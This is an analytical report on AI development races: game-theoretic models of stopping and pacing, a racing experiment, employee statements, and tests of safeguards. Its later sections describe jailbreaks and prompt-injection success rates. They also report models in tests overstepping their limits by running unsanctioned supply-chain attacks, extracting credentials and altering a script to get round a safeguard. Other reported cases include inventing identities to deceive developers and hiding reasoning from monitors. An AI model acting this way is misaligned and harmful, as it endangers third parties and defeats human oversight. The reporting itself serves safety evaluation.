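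Even so, the rule limits how far technology goes if each company sees at once when the other stops. No equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither company gains by departing alone) takes technology past the point where two level competitors would stop under this rule. If Halden stops at that point, Tarn sees it and now really does face a rival that stands still, so Tarn stops too. Halden can foresee this and knows that stopping won't hand Tarn the market. They don't need an agreement or a regulator, as long as each can see what the other does and is confident that both are rational. There is also a lower limit, because the leading company will go at least as far as a monopolist would.

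But the ceiling can be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the unit of time is a year, progress raises a developer's profit by 30% a year through better products and by another 50% a year by drawing customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year. If the two companies couldn't win customers from each other, both would stop after one year, having run a 22% chance of disaster. With competition for customers, they stop after three and a half years, by which time the chance has reached 78%. They do restrain themselves jointly, but only after taking a risk that few people outside the two companies would accept.

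The model also assumes that the danger comes from developing a technology, not from having it. If the hazard persists after everyone has stopped, stopping only prevents it from growing, so a severe hazard that further development wouldn't increase gives nobody a reason to stop. A higher hazard at every level can even prolong the race, because companies that already face a large risk have less of a future to protect. In reality, both developing and having the technology are probably dangerous. The agents that escaped from training environments in 2026 were a danger of development, but thieves and criminals can misuse a finished model for as long as it exists.

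### Slow news and distrust

A company benefits from stopping first only if its rival finds out and stops too. Until then, the company that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger. If companies are slow enough to find out that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it makes a disaster certain. Equilibria in which both companies stop still exist in that case.

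In another example, a developer's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, the discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a developer takes more than 15 years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. If developers find out sooner, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling. The shorter the delay, the smaller the overshoot.

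Distrust does more damage, which Fudenberg and Koh model by supposing that each company might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a company need not be irrational in the ordinary sense, since its managers may sincerely believe the danger is near zero. When companies have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, rational companies can stop together at an agreed moment or race forever, but neither will stop first. When trust is high, a rational company benefits from stopping first. If the odds that a rival is rational are four times the threshold for that benefit, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most one in 16.

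Better monitoring can make it harder for the companies to stop together. Suppose, with the values above, that each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. They can still stop together if news of a stop takes two and a half years on average to arrive, but if it takes one year, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. When news arrives sooner, each company has less to lose by racing on while it waits for proof that its rival has stopped, so it is more tempted to wait. Once the delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

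The 8% figure is very low because racing in this example would almost certainly end in disaster. Even a small chance that others will also stop is then enough to justify stopping.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can slow down without stopping for good, as Amodei proposes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, two developers each choose a speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced technology is above the threshold, but it can happen then even if both developers have stopped advancing.

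Suppose both companies start at the threshold, and the hazard rate is a constant *h* once technology passes it. Profit grows at rate *a* when both advance at full speed, and the companies discount the future at rate *r*. If they race forever, the expected present value of profit shrinks at rate *r* − *a* + *h*, because growth offsets part of the discounting while the chance of disaster adds to it. The total is worth 1/(*r* − *a* + *h*) years of current profit. If they pace, profit grows at the slower rate *g*·*a* with no hazard, and the total is worth 1/(*r* − *g*·*a*) years.

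With *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5 a year, the values in years of current profit are:

| Hazard rate per year | Both race forever | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

At a hazard rate of 0.1, racing forever leads to a disaster after ten years on average, and the companies still prefer it because so much of the profit comes early. They prefer pacing only when the hazard rate exceeds 0.2, which is equivalent to an 18% chance of disaster within a year. These companies count only their own lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for harm to others would make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research would also help. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, pacing is worth 5, which matches the value of racing at a hazard rate of only 0.1.

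This comparison concerns what the companies would choose together, and it is not the full equilibrium condition. It settles whether pacing can be an equilibrium, but not whether racing can be one as well. For that, one also needs to know how much a company's profit grows when it alone advances. Call that rate *α*. It is larger than *a*, because when both advance, the rival's progress takes some of the gain away. With a constant hazard there are three regions:

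| Hazard rate | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)*a* | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *g*)*a* and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 0.3, both companies prefer pacing. If *α* is 0.8, the upper boundary is 0.4, so they may pace but may also get stuck in a race that neither wants. If *α* is 0.5, the boundary is 0.25, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. The more one company's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazard rates at which they can get stuck.

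In the middle region, a company cannot get its rival to pace too just by slowing down. In an example with other values, a company with a slight lead paces while its rival catches up, then has to resume racing because the rival never slows. It ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter a company that cares only about profit. Each company can instead pace for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after any breach. Neither then gains by breaking away, provided that pacing is worth at least as much as racing. No such threat can sustain permanent pacing when racing is worth more.

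Two features of the pacing strategy make it harder to apply to today's developers. First, the follower races until it draws level, and a leader that cooperates has to wait for it. Vance and Hegseth reject waiting for China. Second, the strategy fails if safety is already too far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up means forgoing growth while the danger continues. In the worked example, at a hazard rate of 0.3, two companies that are level would accept a full pause of up to about eight months for safety to catch up, but would rather race if it needed longer.

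Being able to hide work makes a breach more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only once it is deployed. A company that secretly speeds up can extend its lead throughout the lag before its rival responds. Pacing fails at low hazard rates even without a lag, and survives any lag at high ones. At rates in between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With *α* = 0.8 and the other values of the worked example, pacing withstands a lag of two years at a hazard rate of 0.3. At a rate of 0.22 it withstands only four months, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos.

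Armstrong and his colleagues found that information about rivals raises the danger, while in this model it makes restraint easier. Teams in Armstrong's model decide only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to beat it. Developers that interact repeatedly can also use it to respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could shorten the lag before that response.

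### Three developers and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assigns dates and probabilities to a race between three identical developers. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake. Delay can reduce the risk because safety knowledge accumulates with time and makes each later step less dangerous.

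Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff. The table also shows what happens if the rule can delay the end by at most a year, if only one developer restrains itself, and if all three must raise safety's share of their computing from 5% to 25% with no limit on speed.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
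|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One developer restrains itself | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | about 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| All three race with more safety work | 75% | about 16 months | 54% |

The last two lengths come from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule is close to a pause, since developers spend almost nothing on capability research. They still finish in under six years because the model assumes their computing capacity doubles every six months.

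Gan then examines why the developers race so fast. He adds up the hazard rate over time and calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the total to be worth accepting. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.0025, which is the discount rate. For a racing developer, it must be at least 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 comes from discounting and 0.005 from shared hazard, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition for the prize.

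It is harder to say how much of the extra risk each cause explains, because the two causes multiply each other and the result depends on which is removed first. If the contest disappears first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If every developer first takes full account of its own danger, the contest explains only 39% of the difference. The average of the two orders is 65%. In a scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

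Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research and chooses the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest has to explain whatever discounting and shared hazard cannot. These percentages are therefore not evidence of how fiercely AI companies compete. The exercise does show that companies would have to care a great deal about coming first if they believed in a 75% risk and still raced at that speed.

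### What one developer's restraint achieves

When one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the takeoff ends about two months later than it otherwise would. Gan concludes that one developer acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. The rivals slow down only if the prize is large relative to what a company keeps if it loses. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one developer makes the others speed up.

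But in this model, one developer acting alone still reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Most of that reduction would occur even if its rivals did not react. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to 61% if they carried on at 50%. Each developer's research adds to the total danger, so a company that nearly stops removes almost a third of it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most advanced technology. If one of two equally advanced companies stops and the other carries on, the danger is as great as before. Whether unilateral restraint is pointless therefore depends heavily on how AI creates risk, which is a question about the technology rather than competition. If each developer that trains a powerful model runs a separate risk of losing control of it, having fewer such developers reduces the total risk. But if the danger is that AI of a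 certain capability exists at all, one company's absence only postpones it, as the replacement argument holds.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accept audits of their safety controls but no limit on speed. In the model, audits don't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from arriving early. They may even speed it up. When every developer has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, each further step is less dangerous. Developers therefore raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, the maximum the rule allows.

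The extra safety work still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If audits really did make companies do five times as much safety work, they would meet the test for a cosmetic measure as a way of slowing development, but not as a way of reducing the risk. Combined with a common rule on speed, the same safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

Complete openness is the only other thing that slows the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each would face the full danger of its own work. Developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan calls this an ideal. Real releases come late and leave things out, and they also reach foreign rivals, whom his model omits. An open-weight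 release is a poor approximation because it shares a finished model but not necessarily the methods behind it.

### How many developers

In Gan's model, a race becomes more dangerous as more developers join. With two developers, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, they put all the resources they don't spend on safety into capability research, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

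Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work), and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If more companies share the same total resources, they shift resources from safety to speed.

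When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This result is a mathematical version of the replacement argument, and it might explain how executives can sincerely warn of disaster while building the technology they warn about. It also implies that such executives have a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds every company spares them a race that none of them expects to profit from. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either altruism or a plot against smaller rivals.

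But rivals respond to one another in this model. If a company convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan finds that rivals may either slow down or speed up in response. A company considering restraint would have to know which response to expect, and it can't learn that from either model.

The effect of resources on safety also depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring the expected arrival forward. In a small market they can also make it safer, because companies then have enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they increase the danger. Restricting computing power may therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That policy would benefit the largest developers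 and resembles the "moat" that Rolfes accuses them of building. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could also help by making private companies more cautious.

### Assumptions behind the results

The hazard rate determines the outcome in all these models, and nobody has measured it. Gan takes his 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his 25% from one team's forecast of an AI takeover by 2100. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Below about 12%, his model cannot reproduce the racing speed he assumes, because discounting and shared hazard alone would make developers go faster. At the risk the median researcher expects, removing the contest would therefore not slow developers even to that speed.

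Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the two companies agree on the hazard. In the worked example, a company that believes the hazard is 0.1 wants to race and one that believes it is 0.3 wants to pace, and monitoring will not resolve that disagreement. Because companies act on what they believe, evidence that persuaded both of a high hazard could do more for joint restraint than better monitoring of each other's data centres, even if the actual hazard stayed the same.

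These models also don't represent some of the actors in the real race well. The modelled developers are identical apart from any lead they build, so none of them resembles a Chinese developer that trails by six months or more and learns by copying. They maximise profit, whereas a government may fear domination by another state more than any commercial loss. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China, but neither paper models that fear. Adding it would make stopping first worse for a player and could turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

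The numbers are illustrative. Gan describes his as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's capabilities or of the actual risk, and the growth and discount rates in the worked examples are just as arbitrary. All four 2026 papers are preprints or working papers, which other economists have had only months to check. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all its output himself.

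## Experiments and surveys on how people behave in a race

In the models, companies calculate which action has the highest payoff and take it. Managers may instead copy a rival without calculating, or trust a rival more than they would if they had calculated. Researchers can study this by watching people race for money in an experiment, or by looking at what people inside the AI companies say they would do.

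### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid online workers to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Many dropped out, mostly because they ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, which left 338 for the main analysis. Their average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each earned £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

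The researchers paired players at random. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both played safe, each earned one unit of experimental money for the round, and if both played unsafe, each earned two. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

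Only winners, including tied ones, risked a "setback", which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who won with half unsafe choices had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept the small payments from each round.

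The table gives a player's average earnings, in units, if neither player changes their choice during the game. It uses nine rounds, the average length that the stopping rule implies.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

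When the maximum risk is 10%, racing earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. When it is 60% or 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other. A player in the 60% group choosing between the two plans should play safe if the chance that the rival will do so is above 68%. In the 90% group, a 3% chance is enough.

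But players could change course during the race, so they still faced some of the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's average earnings from 59 units to 99. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to always play safe at any of the three risk levels. Two AI companies that had agreed to go slowly would face a similar problem if a short sprint at the end could decide who won.

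### What the players did

From the second round on, players in the 10% group chose unsafe development 64% of the time, compared with 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. They also expected people who liked gambling to choose unsafe development more often. To measure this, they offered players six bets, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of two or 70, but the choice of bet did not predict behaviour in the race.

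The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, its members played unsafe significantly more often than the others. However, 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play is no longer significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and partners' influence on each other. It is therefore uncertain whether the players responded to the level of risk at all.

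The players responded more clearly to each other. Their odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The size of this effect depends on the method. The ratio was 1.9 among players who had themselves just played safe. It fell to 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the analysis planned in advance, which gives each pair its own average level of unsafe play. Some of the imitation is probably real, because players were matched at random and two who ignored each other would have had little reason to make similar choices.

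The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each further step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but that result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. By the same estimates, players who had just chosen unsafe development were somewhat more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. This could mean that careful leaders ease off while reckless leaders keep racing, which is a different explanation from fear of falling behind. Earlier experiments on contests offer more support for the fear explanation. In several that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took a larger share.

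The researchers had not planned the analyses of position and of rivals' moves, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. They also built a model in which players copy each other's successful strategies. At the highest risk, the most successful strategy starts safe and then repeats the rival's last move. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, never wins, and so never faces a setback. But the model fits the data only with so much randomness that a player comparing two strategies adopts one that earns 50 units more only 62% of the time.

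In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the companies behind in the race. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared danger that gives the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models a reason to stop together. The players also couldn't talk, inspect each other's work or sign an agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep one. A company has lawyers, a reputation and far more than £2 at stake, which might make it more careful or more determined to win. The experiment does suggest that people match a reckless rival even without pressure from investors.

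### What employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered 1,386 signatures. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

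They asked only that the US government back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and they set no date or danger level at which anyone should. Employees could therefore sign the request whether they wanted an immediate pause or expected never to need the tools.

Senior people signed too, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Their names make it harder to dismiss the concern as that of a few dissidents. They also made signing safer for everyone else, since an Anthropic employee risks little by publicly agreeing with the chief executive. The signatories were self-selected, so even a large number of signatures doesn't show what share of the industry's staff agree.

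Some signatories added comments that went beyond the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on slowing down together. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge matters a good deal in an assurance game, because a company that would stop if its rivals did must know that they feel the same way, and they must know it of the company. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved, which they could do without slowing down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

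### A pause if everyone paused

Hassabis's "I think so" was his answer to a question from Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the journalist Robert Wright, reports that she asked him to imagine that all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause work on bigger models so that regulation could catch up and society could adjust. Hassabis added that he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came near.

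Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei said he would prefer such a pause, but that an agreement binding both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Companies that knew they were in an assurance game would not need enforcement, so his answer suggests that he thinks somebody would gain by breaking the agreement. He may be thinking of a rival that would race whatever the others did, or of an incentive to break the agreement that his own company would share.

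The two men also disagreed about how soon a pause would matter. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises their joint session at Davos, where Amodei expected AI at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave human-level abilities a 50% chance by the end of the decade. With forecasts this different, two companies could both sincerely want a joint pause and still disagree about when to begin it.

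Chang's question assumed that everyone else was already willing, which removed the main difficulty. Hassabis could say yes without expecting to have to act on it, since nobody thought the condition would be met. Promises of this type are weak evidence even in an assurance game, because an honest company and a deceitful one would both make them. In the example with Halden and Tarn, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rival stops and only 2 if its rival races, so it gains if the rival believes its promise to stop.

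Companies give up little more when they publicly endorse limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei's rivals backed his September proposal within nine hours. On 30 November Google DeepMind joined Anthropic and OpenAI in calling for strict limits, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Repeating the promise in front of employees, investors and legislators makes it more embarrassing to break, but a company only reveals its priorities when it gives something up. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as such a sacrifice. According to The Business Times, he wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

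### Doubts inside the companies

Some people inside the companies favor restraint regardless of what rivals do. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, for Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people inside and outside the two companies who were familiar with the debates, said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

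People in that last group seem to see the race as Grace's "suicide race", in which it is best to hold off whatever the rival does. Mills doesn't say how many of them there are, and worried staff have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented staff. Some of her sources feared that executives would put profit before safety. If they are right, surveys of researchers would be a poor guide to what the companies will do, because the researchers don't make the decision.

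The doubts also concern release more than development. One option under discussion was to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. The companies would lose sales but could still use the models to build better ones, so the race could continue out of public view. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

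### Which game they think they are playing

Taken at face value, these statements describe an assurance game. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei said in Davos that he would keep racing if everyone else stopped, and the employees' main complaint is that no company can safely go first. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same things. The staff who want to stop training regardless of what rivals do fit a prisoner's dilemma less well, because a player in one would never choose to stop.

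The answer also depends on how much danger people see. The signatories of an open letter may see more than the median AI researcher, who puts the risk at 5 to 10% in the surveys that Gan cites. In Grace's game, a risk of that size leaves an arms race in place if disaster is about as bad as losing to a rival, but it may create an assurance game if disaster is ten times worse. So two people who accept the same forecast can disagree about whether to stop when a rival does, because one of them thinks losing is nearly as bad as extinction. Vance's remark about being "enslaved" suggests he is closer to that view than the employees are.

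An assurance game is a moderately better description of the situation for researchers at the leading American companies. There is much less reason to think it describes the American government, and these statements provide no evidence about Chinese developers. Even in an assurance game, players may not choose safety on their own. In the experiment's 60% and 90% groups, two players who both stayed safe would have earned far more than two who both raced, but players still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

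## Tests of whether the safeguards in use work

A developer that refuses to slow down may still do less harm if its safety measures work. Critics who call those measures a fig leaf often mean that they don't. Whether a measure works depends on its purpose. Some measures are meant to stop people from misusing a model, others to make the model itself behave as intended, and tests before release are meant to show how dangerous it is. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it treated misuse and misbehaviour as separate problems. It wanted to stop malicious people from using the model to attack well-protected computer systems, and to stop the model from taking unauthorised action itself.

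### What it takes to get past a safeguard

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, restrict access, and use filters called classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for many different harmful requests.

The best evidence that safeguards make misuse harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI records how long its staff take to find universal jailbreaks in new models. In December 2025, it reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But AISI found a way past the safeguards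 on every system it tested, and the level of protection differed between companies.

The need for several hours of expert work will deter a curious student and probably many people with worse intentions, but not a criminal group or a state. Only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to do this work, because sharing it takes almost no effort and it works until the developer notices and repairs the gap. The search doesn't have to take up an expert's time either, since in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

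OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes tests of the model's trained refusal alone, without classifiers. In one test, Astra refused more of a fixed set of hostile requests about biology, violence and hacking than its predecessors did. Other AI models had written these requests to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI chose ones that had worked, so the comparison favors Astra. A second test is more convincing because the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers and differed from those OpenAI had used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models.

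OpenAI counted the second test as passed only if Astra withstood every attempt an attacker made. The reason for this rule is clearest in OpenAI's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that someone else's agent will read. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

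| Attempts | If 96.23% of attacks fail | If 99.79% of attacks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

The improvement is large against someone who tries ten times but small against someone who tries 1,000 times. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar attacks tend to fail together, which helps the defender, and an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the table shows. A company gains much more from the higher figure if it also notices and blocks an account after 20 attempts than if it lets the attacker continue.

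Jailbreak resistance doesn't always improve from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it disclosed that this resistance had fallen. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI then adjusted where both models refuse high-risk requests, which partly made up for the loss.

### What the safeguards hold back

A safeguard matters more if the model behind it can do more damage. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving any route for an attacker, and told OpenAI's models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve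 hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and its length as 15.4 hours.

A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had automated protection but no security staff watching it. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Even so, the safeguards on the public versions are meant to stop customers from using a skill that a company would otherwise have to hire specialists for. The most useful experiment would run the same models on the same network with the safeguards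 on. Comparing the success rates would show how many attacks the safeguards prevent, at least when the attacker simply asks. A second group of runs could give the attacker a day to find a jailbreak first.

All of this concerns models that developers run on their own computers. Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and refusals, so filtering the training data matters more. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the dangerous ability and left the useful ones. Fine-tuning, in which someone trains the finished model further on their own data, may bring the dangerous ability back.

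Open-weight models also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model can keep a capability from attackers. In July AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model keeps a determined attacker from using its cyber skills for perhaps half a year. That delay is still worth having because it gives software companies time to find and fix the flaws the model would exploit.

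### A more capable model that attacks more often

Developers also train models to stay within their instructions even when breaking them would help finish a task. By December 2025, AISI had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI disclosed that by the following summer, agents in one of its security exercises had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

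AISI then ran a pre-release test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the researchers told the model only to complete a cybersecurity test. They used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate every computer, website and person the tested model deals with, so the tested model could not reach a real target. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

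OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't explain all of the attacks.

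Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question. A human who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but developers use agents largely so that nobody has to be there to answer them.

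The percentages reflect both willingness and skill, because AISI counted completed attacks. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it couldn't carry out an attack it was willing to make. The combination is what matters when deciding whether to release the model, but anyone judging whether OpenAI's alignment training is improving would need to know how much of the rise is due to skill.

AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it attack more freely because nobody could get hurt, or less freely because it suspected a test. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

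### Why OpenAI's own tests point the other way

OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran both models through a simulation of coding tasks that its own staff had set, and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one of the 34 cases, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

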